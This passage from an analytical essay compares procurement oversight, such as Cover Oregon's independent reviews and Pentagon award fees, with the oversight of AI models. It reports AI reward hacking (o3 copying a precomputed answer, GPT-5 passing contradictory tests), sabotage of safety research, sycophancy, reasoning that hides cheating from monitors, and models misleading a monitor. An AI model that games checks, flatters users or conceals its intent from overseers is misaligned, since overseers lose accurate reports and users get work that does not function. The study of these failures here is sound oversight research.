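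In August 2026 the Pentagon proposed collecting cost data automatically. That would help with only one of the three numbers, because someone would still have to judge how much work is finished.

### Reasoning traces as working records

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, is informative for much the same reason as a contractor's books. On a hard problem, a model needs to write down its intermediate steps to use them later, so a supervisor who reads the trace sees part of the work rather than just a report on it.

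In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested how much this helps. They had one AI model watch another for reward hacking on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95 percent of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, and 60 percent when it could see only the actions and results.

The researchers then penalised the model in training whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer showed that it intended to. The A-12 companies' forecasts became unreliable in similar circumstances, since an unfavourable forecast would have cost them money. But a contractor that distorts its forecast can still keep accurate books for its supervisor to check. With a model trained this way, the only better record may be a log of its actions.

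A trace is also less informative when the model doesn't need it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, so this doesn't show that traces are equally incomplete on long, difficult tasks. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when the task was too hard to complete without written reasoning. But these experiments used models from 2025, and a more capable model can do more without writing its steps down.

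The 2026 tests of confessions suggest that a monitor often does better with a model's working record than with a report the model writes for its supervisor. But the working record can mislead too, as it did when Anthropic's monitor accepted Mythos 5's reasoning. Betti made a similar mistake when he accepted the companies' assurances over figures from their own books.

Earned value reports separate the numbers from the contractor's explanation of them, so an analyst can calculate the index before reading the explanation. A reasoning trace mixes the record of the work with the model's justification for it. Checking the actions without the reasoning restores some of that separation. A supervisor could also copy the Pentagon's rule about low forecasts and require a written explanation whenever that check gives a worse result than the agent's own account. Someone other than the agent would have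 to write it, or the supervisor would again be relying on the agent's assurances.

Baker and colleagues' results suggest that when a trace reveals cheating, penalising the trace can remove the warning without stopping the cheating. Beach's inquiry faced a similar problem with people, and recommended rewarding programme managers who present the full range of risks. Rather than penalise the trace, a developer can fix the task so that it no longer rewards cheating. Even then, a developer who keeps adjusting training until the monitor stops flagging cheating may select a model whose reasoning only appears free of it.

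## Oregon's health insurance exchange, 2011 to 2014: independent checks that went unused

A buyer who doubts a contractor's records can hire someone else to examine the work while it is under way. Oregon hired the consulting firm Maximus to do this while building Cover Oregon, a website where residents were supposed to buy health insurance. Maximus began warning of serious problems in November 2011. The site was due to open on October 1, 2013, but never opened to the public. Northwest News Network's *Congressional Panel Issues Dueling Reports on Cover Oregon* (2016) puts the cost at more than $300 million in federal money.

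### What independent verification and validation means

The formal name for this kind of review is independent verification and validation. GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Its Independent Acquisition Reviews* (2011) defines verification as checking that a system meets its written requirements ("you built the product right") and validation as checking that it does what its users need ("you built the right product"). The loan calculation in Britain's rail competition could have passed verification but not validation, because its arithmetic was correct but it answered the wrong question.

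A fully independent reviewer has three kinds of independence:

- technical: the reviewers have not worked on the system;
- managerial: they answer to a different manager from the developers, choose what to examine, and report without the developers' approval;
- financial: a separate organisation controls their budget, so the project can't cut it or use it to put pressure on them.

GAO also drew up five elements of an effective review from industry standards and the practice of federal agencies. An agency should:

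1. choose which projects to review according to risk, such as the harm an undetected error could do;
2. set standards for the reviewers' independence, and have them report to the officials who oversee the project as well as to its managers;
3. define what the reviewers will examine and what counts as passing;
4. work out what staff, money and tools they need;
5. settle who must respond to the findings and how, and check whether the reviews are effective.

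Agencies often pay for reviews without doing much of this. At the Department of Homeland Security, 35 of 41 major computing programmes reported that they used independent reviewers or planned to. GAO examined eight of them, whose reviews would cost about $91 million in total. It rated each on the five elements and gave full marks in only 2 of the 40 ratings. The department didn't know how many of its programmes used reviewers or whether the reviews helped.

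GAO cites a 1999 study published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that found independent reviewers helped developers find more faults, find them earlier and fix them faster.

### What Maximus reported

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 allowed each state to build its own insurance exchange, and Oregon chose an unusually ambitious design. Its system would sell private insurance and decide who qualified for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), food aid and other benefits. A state agency, the Oregon Health Authority, would develop the technology and hand it to Cover Oregon, a new public corporation. The software company Oracle supplied the main products and many of the programmers.

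The fullest account of what followed is First Data's *Cover Oregon Website Implementation Assessment* (2014). The governor's office commissioned it, and the 67 people interviewed were not under oath, but First Data checked their statements against more than 3,200 documents where it could.

Oregon had planned to hire a system integrator, a firm responsible for making the parts of a system work together. Carolyn Lawson, the Health Authority's new technology chief, dropped this plan in 2011. Lawson told First Data that no integrator wanted the job on Oregon's budget, while other officials said the state wanted to depend less on outside firms. In its first report, issued that November, Maximus warned that the state would now be its own prime contractor and carry more of the risk. It added that no other state was using Oracle's products for a similar project.

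*Audit reports chronicle Cover Oregon's failure* (2014), the television station KATU's account of the Maximus reports, quotes another warning from that month that the delivery date was "unrelated to technical estimates" and that the project had yet to hire three-quarters of its staff. Federal law set the date, so Oregon could not move it, but the state could have built a smaller system or prepared a fallback. Maximus later recommended both.

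In August 2012 Maximus rated every status category in one monthly report red, meaning high risk. A state legislator passed Maximus's concerns on to the governor and warned of a "multi-million dollar" fiasco, but the governor's office soon heard that the project was on track. In January 2013 Maximus reported that no document made clear who had authority over what. The project's executive committee stopped holding formal meetings the same month.

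By September 2013 the software was failing badly. According to KATU, staff planned 780 tests for one week and ran 74, all of which failed. Maximus's report for September advised Cover Oregon to withhold payment from Oracle, which mostly charged by the hour, until state lawyers had reviewed its performance. But *Oracle Was Primary Cause of Oregon’s Failed Health Insurance Exchange Website* (2016), by House Oversight Committee Democrats, dates the report to October 28, four weeks after the planned launch. Maximus had given earlier warnings in time to help, but its most forceful advice came too late.

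On September 28 Cover Oregon's complete trial of the website failed. Two days later the exchange told the governor's office that the site would not open on time. The state hired 382 temporary workers to process applications by hand. In April 2014 Cover Oregon's board voted to switch to the federal website.

### Where the warnings stopped

Twelve days before the failed trial, Cover Oregon's director, Rocky King, ended a presentation to legislators by saying, "We are on track to launch." He had told the legislative committee overseeing the project much the same each month. Several committee members told First Data that they had never received Maximus's reports and did not know the firm was reviewing the project.

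The reports reached the legislature's budget analysts, who had similar concerns. First Data couldn't establish why the reports went no further. Cover Oregon's board received only some of them, and until October 2013 it kept voting that King was complying with a policy that required the project to be on schedule.

King told First Data that Oracle's leaders had promised to be ready "and I trusted them". He also admitted, "I let the dream affect my judgment." This sounds more like optimism bias than strategic misrepresentation, although it is King's own explanation, given after the failure. John Betti had similarly relied on the contractors' assurances about the A-12.

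As with the A-12, the contractor's working records were more informative than its promises. Oracle kept a dashboard that compared the work finished with its estimate for the whole job. First Data's figures from it, with the remaining hours worked out from them, are:

| | May 1, 2013 | August 21, 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours of work finished | 5,696 | 7,911 |
| Estimated hours for the whole job | 7,408 | 8,983 |
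| Share finished | 76.9% | 88.1% |
| Hours remaining | 1,712 | 1,072 |

In 16 weeks the programmers completed 2,215 hours of work, but the remaining work shrank by only 640 hours because the estimate of total work kept growing. At that rate they needed another 27 weeks and would have finished in late February 2014, but the launch was less than six weeks away. Members of Cover Oregon's project team told First Data that they had "almost zero" visibility into these dashboards.

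First Data found that leaders who did see Maximus's reports came to think constant red ratings were normal for such a large project on such a tight schedule. The number of red ratings could also be misleading. KATU reports that in October 2012 Maximus rated only 4 of 16 categories high-risk, which looks like an improvement, but two of the four were the schedule and cooperation between the agencies.

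Other officials took the warnings seriously but had no power to act on them. A 2011 law had taken control of the Health Authority's technology contracts away from the state's central administrative department. According to First Data, none of the outside overseers could make the project follow their recommendations. Federal officials could have intervened, but some of the status reports they received left out Maximus's ratings, and in mid-September they cleared Cover Oregon to continue towards the launch.

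Cover Oregon's backup plans dealt only with outages of a day or two. When state employees asked about a broader plan, Cover Oregon's staff said none was needed. The Health Authority separately prepared a way to enrol people in Medicaid on paper, which worked. A warning that can't save a project is still useful if it persuades someone to prepare for failure.

### Oracle's account

Oracle blamed the state. First Data asked to interview six of Oracle's project staff, but Oracle made available only its chief corporate architect, who joined the project only in November 2013. The architect said that Oregon kept changing its requirements, made changes without recording them, supplied test cases late and should have hired an integrator. Some of this is clearly right, since Maximus had also criticised the lack of an integrator and the incomplete requirements.

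In a letter to Congress, Johnson-McKewan (2016), a lawyer for Oracle, went further, arguing that Oracle worked at the state's direction and that no contract required it to deliver anything specific by October 2013. Johnson-McKewan also argued that Oregon could not claim surprise, because its own quality reviewer, Maximus, had warned it for months. Oracle was thus citing Maximus's reports in its defence, although it had not made Maximus's work easy. KATU quotes an October 2013 email in which the consultant John Cvetko complained that he had asked Oracle many times about its basic engineering practices, "only to be ignored".

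Oracle maintains that the system eventually worked and that Oregon abandoned it for political reasons. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Investigative Report on Cover Oregon* presents a Republican staff report that also alleged political interference. The committee's Democrats blamed Oracle. They cited testimony that in late February 2014 people could enrol through the site only about half the time, and an internal Oracle review that found the system failed the "laugh test".

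Both reports are partisan, but the Democrats' strongest evidence comes from Oracle's own engineers. It shows that Oracle's work was poor but doesn't show that Oregon managed the project well, so the two sides' main accusations can both be true.

### Reviewers at NASA and Veterans Affairs

NASA's reviewers have a much stronger position than Maximus had. In 1992 GAO warned that NASA's approach to space station software increased safety and cost risks. The next year NASA adopted an agency-wide policy of independent review, because software failures had cost money, caused missions to fail and endangered lives.

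According to GAO, the programme's reviewers belong to an internal organisation with no technical, managerial or financial ties to the developers. A board recommends projects for review based on criteria such as complexity and human safety, and NASA's safety chief authorises reviews of the riskiest. The reviewers follow set procedures with pass or fail criteria, and another group checks the quality of their work across all projects.

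NASA has found that rigorous reviews return more than they cost. This is modest evidence, because it is NASA's own assessment and GAO gives no figure for the return. NASA also employs many engineers who can understand a reviewer's findings and fix the faults, while First Data heard repeatedly that Oregon was short of qualified staff.

Maximus worked for the two organisations that ran the project. According to the House Democrats' report, Maximus later took on some of the testing, so it was no longer fully separate from the work. Its reports were still blunt, which suggests that greater independence would not have saved the project unless someone also had to act on its findings.

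A project can get better at acting on its reviewers' findings. The Department of Veterans Affairs has been replacing its financial system since 2016. GAO's *VA Should Improve Its Requirements Development, Cost Estimate, and Schedule* (2025) reports that the programme had carried out only 27 percent of its reviewers' recommendations by April 2020. By November 2024, it had resolved 93 percent of the findings and recommendations made since 2021.

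That improvement is partly misleading. The programme had cut the reviewers' funding, and they had stopped examining several areas, including hardware and the transfer of data from the old system. This narrower review made it easier to resolve nearly all the findings. GAO also judged the programme's cost estimate and schedule unreliable, so the programme could resolve almost every finding and still not know when it would finish.

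### Outside audits of AI developers

The AI safety laws of California and New York do not require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under those laws, developers choose whether to invite outside auditors and what to show them. Anthropic, for example, agreed to let METR investigate its cybersecurity incidents.

Illinois enacted a stricter law in July 2026. From January 1, 2028, large developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models) must hire an outside auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any deviations and recommend improvements.

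Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. This should rule out an auditor that owns shares in the developer. It does not provide financial independence in GAO's sense, because the developer still chooses the auditor and presumably pays its fee, which gives an auditor that wants next year's contract a reason to be lenient.

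The audit is also narrow. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an "independent audit of compliance" with its section on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Such an audit is closer to verification than to validation. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test it promised in its framework without checking whether those tests would detect a dangerous model.

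An outsider judging the model itself would need to test it, and probably also see internal records and talk to the staff who trained it. The law encourages this only indirectly. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that developers must disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, so a developer that used none would have to say so. An evaluator with access still depends on the developer's cooperation. Oracle was able to ignore questions even though Oregon was paying for both the work and the review.

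The findings should at least reach more people than Maximus's did. The developer must publish a summary within 30 days, and the technology supplier Carahsoft says in its guide to the law that the state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive the results. Employees will also be able to report problems anonymously, and the results of that process will go to the company's directors every quarter.

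It is less clear who must act on an audit's findings. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a developer could probably ignore a recommendation that went beyond its legal duties. First Data describes an Oregon bill, introduced after the website failed, that was stronger on this point. It would have required independent reviews of large state computing projects and made the officials who received the reports act on any problems in them.

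An annual audit is also too slow for many decisions about AI. Developers release new models every few months, so a company could release a model and replace it between two audits. Even Maximus, which reported every month, delivered its advice on payment after the launch date.

### Using one AI system to check another

People who supervise AI agents can't hire a consulting firm to check every task, so the checker will often be another AI system. The three kinds of independence are a useful guide to setting up that checker.

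A second copy of the same model has little technical independence, because it probably shares the agent's blind spots. A model from another developer may share fewer of them. But even a separate checker can be misled if it relies on the agent's explanations, as Anthropic's monitor did with Mythos 5.

Managerial independence requires that the agent not control what the checker sees. A checker that reads only the agent's summary is like the legislators who heard only King's briefings. Financial independence requires setting aside computing power for checks before the work begins. If the work and the checks share one budget, a team that runs short will be tempted to cut the checks, as Veterans Affairs did.

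Unlike Oregon's officials, supervisors of AI agents can decide in advance what a warning will trigger. For example, software can pause an agent whenever the checker flags its work. Such a rule will survive only if a fair share of the warnings are right. Suppose agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day and misbehave in 10 of them. A checker that catches 9 of the 10 but also flags 5 percent of the harmless tasks will raise about 509 alarms a day, of which 500 are false. Investigators will probably start to dismiss the alarms or switch off the pause. If the checker flagged only 0.1 percent of harmless tasks, it would raise about 10 false alarms a day and 9 real ones, and someone could look into them all.

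Maximus's warnings were largely right, but officials stopped noticing them, partly because one red report looked much like the next. First Data recommended giving a central state office the power to stop failing projects. A company that runs AI agents could similarly name a person who, after a serious warning, must either stop the agent or record a reason for letting it continue.

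## Pentagon award fees and job-training targets: paying for judged and measured results

Maximus advised Cover Oregon to withhold payment from Oracle, but only after the project had failed. A buyer can instead make part of the payment depend on performance from the start. It can pay more when officials rate the work highly, as the US Department of Defense does with award fees. Or it can pay according to measured results, as a federal job-training programme did in the 1980s and 1990s. AI developers likewise train their models using both judgments and measured results.

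### How an award-fee board works

An award fee is a payment on top of a contractor's costs whose size depends on the buyer's judgement of performance. Officials should use one when they can't set objective targets for cost, schedule or quality in advance. The fee is often the contractor's only source of profit, which ought to give the officials awarding it a lot of influence over the contractor.

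GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) describes the process, which officials typically repeat every six months:

1. Officials who monitor the work report on how the contractor performed.
2. Programme staff summarise the reports for a board. The contractor may submit its own assessment and brief the board.
3. The board compares the evidence with the criteria in the award-fee plan and recommends a rating.
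4. A more senior official, usually from outside the programme, sets the fee, and the contractor can appeal.
5. The same official decides whether the contractor loses any fee it failed to earn or gets another chance at it later, a practice known as rollover.

Rollover greatly weakens the incentive. Suppose a contractor can earn $10 million in each of two periods and scores 90 percent in the second. Scoring 60 percent instead of 90 percent in the first period would lose it $3 million. But if the official rolls all of the unearned fee into the second period, the contractor recovers 90 percent of that loss, and the poor first period costs it only $300,000.

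### High fees on troubled programmes

GAO randomly sampled 93 of 597 large contracts that had award fees or formula-based incentive fees and were active between fiscal years 1999 and 2003. Using full payment records for 63 of the contracts with award fees, it estimated that the median contractor had received 90 percent of the available fee and that the Pentagon had paid about $8 billion in award fees in total. Contractors earned nothing in only 1 percent of evaluation periods. About half the contracts used rollover, which gave contractors a second chance to earn an estimated $669 million.

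Some of the largest fees went to programmes in serious trouble:

| Programme | Rise in development cost | Delay | Award fee paid to main contractor | Share of available fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comanche helicopter | $3.7 billion (41%) | 33 months | $202.5 million | 85% |
| F/A-22 fighter | $10.2 billion (47%) | 27 months | $848.7 million | 91% |
| Joint Strike Fighter | $10.1 billion (30%) | 11 months | $494.0 million | 100% |
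| Space-Based Infrared System High satellites | $3.7 billion (99.5%) | over 12 months | $160.4 million | 74% |

The Joint Strike Fighter's contractor had not earned its full award fee in every period. The programme rolled all of the unearned fee over to later periods, so the contractor had not yet lost any of it.

The $8 billion is an estimate of all award fees paid, not of the amount wasted. A contractor can do good work on a programme that the Pentagon planned badly, and GAO acknowledged that the Pentagon often started programmes with unrealistic estimates and immature technology. High fees on a late aircraft therefore don't prove that the board misjudged the contractor. But when nearly every contractor gets about 90 percent of the available fee, nobody can use the fee to tell a successful programme from a failing one.

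### Why the boards paid so much

The criteria that award-fee boards used seem to have been a bigger problem than poor administration. Officials reported that board members had received training on about 88 percent of award-fee contracts and that boards had met as planned on 86 percent. But on one Navy shipbuilding contract, half the award fee, or $28 million, depended on management criteria such as how responsive the contractor was to officials and whether its paperwork arrived on time. A contractor could do well on all of these and still deliver the ship late.

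Many plans also paid a large part of the fee for merely satisfactory work. Earlier research that GAO cited found that many board members started from the full fee and looked for reasons to deduct, when they should have started from zero.

Officials on an estimated 77 percent of the contracts believed that the fees had improved performance. They often pointed to greater attention from the contractor's managers, even on programmes that missed their goals. A board that rewards responsiveness will probably get more of it, and may then conclude that the fee is working. The Pentagon could not check whether the fees had improved performance because it did not even track how much it paid in fees.

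The Missile Defense Agency tried rewarding outcomes instead. The contractor for its Airborne Laser had received 95 percent of the available fee despite delays and overruns. In 2002 the agency made a new fee of $73.6 million depend on a successful demonstration by December 2004. The contractor missed the deadline and received none of it, so the new criterion saved money but did not get the laser working on time.

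Formula-based incentive fees had a similar limitation. These fees shrank automatically when a contractor exceeded its target cost, but about half of the 27 contracts that used only this type of fee still went over target or were likely to. The formula worked for one Patriot missile contract, which came in $42 million cheaper, because the buyer already knew a lot about costs. Officials credited the savings to a cost model they had developed on an earlier contract.

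The Pentagon agreed to link fees more closely to outcomes and to issue guidance on rollover. It considered award fees for satisfactory work "fair and reasonable" and only partly accepted GAO's advice to stop paying them. Its position is understandable if the contractor has no other source of profit, but GAO pointed out that a small fixed fee could cover satisfactory work.

### What changed after 2005

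In March 2006 the Pentagon limited rollover to exceptional cases. A year later it banned award fees for unsatisfactory work and capped the fee for satisfactory work at half the available amount. The Department of Defense's *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Award-Fee Language Revision* (2010) finalized a ban on rollover across the federal government. The department's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement; Award-Fee Contracts* (2011) addressed holding back 40 percent of the fee for the final evaluation, when officials can see the finished work.

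The limits on rollover had an early effect. GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2009) found that only 4 percent of the 50 Pentagon contracts it reviewed still used rollover, and estimated that limiting the practice would save more than $450 million on eight programmes by October 2010. According to GAO's *Using Award and Incentive Fees Appropriately*, Congress also cut the Joint Strike Fighter's budget by almost $65 million in one year because of the fees it had rolled over. The programme then began using formulas for software, cost and combat capability to set about 30 percent of its award fee. The contractor scored lower on these than it had under the vaguer criteria, which saved almost $29 million in less than two years.

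Boards elsewhere remained generous. The median award in 2007 was 93 percent of the available fee, according to Pentagon figures, although the new rules were too recent to be fairly judged by that result. One Air Force official told GAO that a contractor "has to do a pretty bad job" to be rated merely good, and that rating still paid over 85 percent of the fee.

The Pentagon's Inspector General examined 27 of the 52 award-fee contracts signed in fiscal years 2019 to 2021. Its *Audit of the DoD's Oversight of Cost-Plus-Award-Fee Contracts* (2024) found that officials had justified the fees on 18 of the 21 contracts that had paid any, but had broken administrative rules on 21 of the 27. On ten contracts, they did not hold back the required 40 percent of the fee. One contractor worked for more than six months before the Air Force approved a plan for judging its work, and still received the full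 fee of $1,978,267.

This audit counted a fee as justified if officials had documented their reasons for it. The Pentagon's data were too unreliable to show whether the fees improved performance. In 2005, GAO had wanted the Pentagon to find this out, and a recommendation from the Defense Department's inspector general to evaluate it was still open in May 2024.

### Job-training targets that did not predict lasting gains

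Officials have less room to be generous when they pay according to a number, but the number has to reflect what they want. The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 funded training for disadvantaged Americans through more than 600 local centres. The Act is known for introducing outcome-based targets to public job training, according to Courty, Heinrich and colleagues (2011). One target was the share of trainees who had a job when they left. A centre that met its targets could receive a larger budget for its next trainees, but couldn't pay the money to staff as bonuses.

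The programme aimed to raise people's earnings above what they would have been without training. Suppose training would raise Ann's annual earnings from $20,000 to $20,500, and Ben's from $8,000 to $11,000. Ben would gain six times as much, but enrolling Ann would improve the centre's measured results more.

*The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) explains why officials used such figures anyway. Measuring a gain requires comparing trainees with similar people who weren't trained, which takes years and costs a lot. A centre's managers need feedback sooner.

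In an experiment at 16 centres, researchers randomly gave eligible applicants access to the programme or barred them from it for 18 months, and followed their jobs and earnings for up to 30 months. In *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (2011), Heckman, Heinrich and Smith divided the adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education and time since their last job, and checked whether the groups that did well on the short-term measures had also gained most from training.

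The short-term measures did not predict the longer-term gains, and sometimes groups that scored better gained less. This may be because training encourages some people to study further, which lowers their earnings at first. The 16 centres had volunteered, so the results may not hold for the whole programme, and 30 months is still a short part of a working life.

Critics of the targets had mainly worried about "cream skimming", in which centres choose applicants like Ann because they will look good in the figures. Heckman and colleagues found little evidence that this made the programme less efficient. Ben's large gain was not typical of low earners. Assuming that training did not change the women's ranking by earnings, those in the bottom fifth gained nothing over 18 months, while most of the others gained around $800. Choosing people with better prospects may therefore have been unfair to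 those most in need without reducing the programme's total benefit.

### Choosing when a trainee leaves

A trainee's result counted only when the centre formally ended their enrolment, and staff had some control over the date. Suppose 60 percent of the people whose enrolment a centre ends each year must have jobs. The centre has 90 people who have finished training, and 50 of them have jobs. If it ends everyone's enrolment, it scores 56 percent and misses the target. If it keeps 10 of the 40 without jobs enrolled until the next year, it scores 50 out of 80, or 62.5 percent, and meets the target, although nobody else has found work.

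Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found that training agencies reported results strategically to increase their awards, and that this also harmed the programme's true goal.

In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke later proposed detecting this kind of gaming by comparing how closely a measure tracks the true goal before and after an organisation starts rewarding it. If the link weakens, people are probably gaming the measure. A measure can therefore do well in a trial and become unreliable once money depends on it. Koning and Heinrich (2013) report that some governments have gone back to paying private providers fixed amounts because of such distortions.

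### Why stronger pay can make results worse

Even an honest agent can respond badly to a strong incentive. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the best-known explanation in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an agent divides its effort between tasks, some of which the principal can measure better than others. The full model also includes the agent's dislike of risk, but a simpler version shows the main result.

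Suppose a trainer spends *p* hours a week finding placements for a group of trainees and *t* hours teaching them skills. Each placement hour produces one placement, which the centre can count, but it can't measure the teaching. The trainer gets satisfaction worth 6 points from each hour of either task, and a bonus of *b* points for each placement. The effort costs the trainer this many points:

½*p*² + ½*t*² + ½*pt*

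The last term means that time spent on one task makes the other more tiring. The trainer adds hours to each task until another hour would cost as much as it brings in:

- for placements, 6 + *b* = *p* + ½*t*
- for teaching, 6 = *t* + ½*p*

Suppose also that a placement is useless without skills, and skills are useless without a placement, so the benefit to the trainees is *p* × *t*:

| Bonus per placement | Placement hours | Teaching hours | Benefit to trainees |
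| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps, before counting its cost to the centre. Doubling it removes the improvement, and doubling it again makes the trainer stop teaching. A manager who saw only the number of placements would think the largest bonus worked best.

The harm comes from the last term in the cost. Without that term, the trainer would teach for six hours whatever the bonus. Holmström and Milgrom therefore suggest giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. If one person has to do both, a weak bonus or a fixed salary may work better than a strong bonus.

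### Training AI on human approval

Developers often train AI models on people's judgements. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then rewards the main model for answers that the second model scores highly. Like an award-fee board, the people comparing answers can base their judgements only on what they notice.

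In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested what happens when human evaluators miss too much. They used human feedback to train models on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems, then gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether each answer was right. The training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. After it, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for reading comprehension and 18 for programming. People with more time would probably have caught more of the errors, but a developer that needs a huge number of judgements can't give each one much time.

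For an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which rewarded something closer to responsiveness. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it released the update because the results from its standard tests and from users who tried it were positive. The Navy's shipbuilding fee had a similar weakness, because a contractor could earn half of it by being pleasant to work with.

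Pentagon officials' reluctance to give low marks is less relevant to AI. Officials may have to work with a contractor for years, and the contractor can appeal its rating. Someone who rates an AI model's answers has neither reason to be generous.

### Training AI on checked results

In mathematics and programming, developers can reward a model for results that a computer checks, such as a program that passes a set of tests. This avoids rewarding flattery, but the tests usually cover only part of what the developer wants. Models can then raise their scores without doing the work, as job centres did by choosing when trainees left.

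*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) measured how often this happens. OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set, mostly of software tasks. METR thought the difference arose largely because the model could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. In one case, METR asked o3 to make a program faster, and the model instead found and returned the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated. When METR later asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted it to cheat like this, it answered no every time, so explaining the goal better would not have been enough.

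*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, measures cheating more cleanly. It changes the tests for programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. A model can pass only by breaking the instructions, so every pass counts as cheating. In a version that used tasks from real software projects and altered a single test in each, GPT-5 cheated 76 percent of the time.

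These models are more than a year old, but newer ones can still pursue a checkable goal by improper means, as Claude models did when they broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

Cheating may also affect a model's behaviour on other tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks where those methods worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, in 12 percent of attempts it also sabotaged safety research that the researchers asked it to help with. When they added training on human approval, the model behaved well in ordinary conversations, where people were most likely to see its behaviour, but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

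### Remedies for reward hacking

Some remedies make the measure harder to cheat. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests from models cut cheating to almost nothing, but the models did worse on ordinary tasks, because programmers legitimately use tests to find their mistakes. A developer could let a model see some tests and keep others hidden for a final check. That would resemble the Pentagon's rule of holding back 40 percent of the fee, except that the model would not know what the final check contained.

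Instructing models not to cheat has a mixed record. On one task where o3 always cheated, METR tried several ways of telling it not to, and it still cheated in at least 70 percent of attempts. On short programming problems, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating from more than 85 percent to 1 percent with stricter instructions. Those instructions told the model to stop and report the problem if the tests were wrong, which gave it an honest alternative to passing. They helped much less on tasks from real software projects. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5 suggest that practice on impossible tasks may also teach models to take the honest alternative.

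MacDiarmid and colleagues tried the opposite instruction and told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated on more than 99 percent of the tasks, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. They attribute this to the model no longer associating cheating with being a badly behaved model in general. The instruction limits the wider damage but doesn't help a user who needs a working program.

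Holmström and Milgrom suggest weakening the incentive, which developers can also do by stopping training earlier. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained models on an imperfect score and tracked a better score that the training did not use. The better score rose at first and then fell, much like the trainees' benefit in the example above, while the imperfect score kept rising. It is difficult to know when to stop, because a developer with a perfect measure of quality would already be using it for training.

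Courty and Marschke's test is a partial answer. A developer can have experts examine a sample of a model's work at several points in training and compare their verdicts with the automatic scores. If high scores predict good work less reliably as training continues, the model is probably learning to pass the tests instead of doing what the developer wants. The sample can be much smaller than the set of training tasks, so the experts can spend hours on each piece instead of minutes.

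## The fighter engine competition of 1984: rival suppliers as a source of information

Experts who examine a sample of work can say whether it is good, but they may not know how much better it could have been. A buyer with only one supplier has the same difficulty. If the supplier says a fault is expensive to fix, the buyer has nobody else to ask. The US Air Force was in this position until February 1984, when it split an order for 160 fighter engines between two companies. Pratt & Whitney, which had supplied every engine for the F-15 and F-16 fighters, got 40, and General Electric (GE) got 120.

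### An engine that met its specification

Pratt's F100 engine gave the Air Force what it had asked for. It produced eight pounds of thrust per pound of weight, while the best earlier fighter engines produced about four. In *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, a RAND study for the Air Force, Camm reports that Pratt's engineers noted early on that the engine would be expensive to maintain, and that officials told them not to worry about that yet.

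The F100 engine entered service in 1974 and wore out quickly. It also sometimes stalled so badly that the pilot had to shut it down and restart it in flight, which was especially dangerous in the single-engine F-16. Pratt said that the engine met the specification and that it would fix the faults if the Air Force paid the full cost.

GE had lost the contests to power both fighters. In 1975 it used its own money to build a test engine from parts of a bomber engine, with a control system that effectively eliminated the stalls. In February 1979 the Air Force gave GE $79.7 million to develop it further. GAO's audit report *Is The Joint Air Force/Navy Alternate Engine Program Workable?* took the view that the programme was not workable, at least as it then stood.

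The Air Force eventually spent about $330 million on GE's engine, the F110, and $227 million on an improved F100. It would have expected to pay $1.5 billion for an entirely new engine. GE's engine cost less because it shared parts with engines the government was already buying for other aircraft.

### The bids

Pratt lobbied hard against a competition. In December 1982 it offered almost 2,300 engines at a fixed price, with warranties. It had refused to give such terms in 1977 and 1978 (Drewes, 1987, *The Air Force and the Great Engine War*). The Air Force turned the offer down because it expected a better one from a competition.

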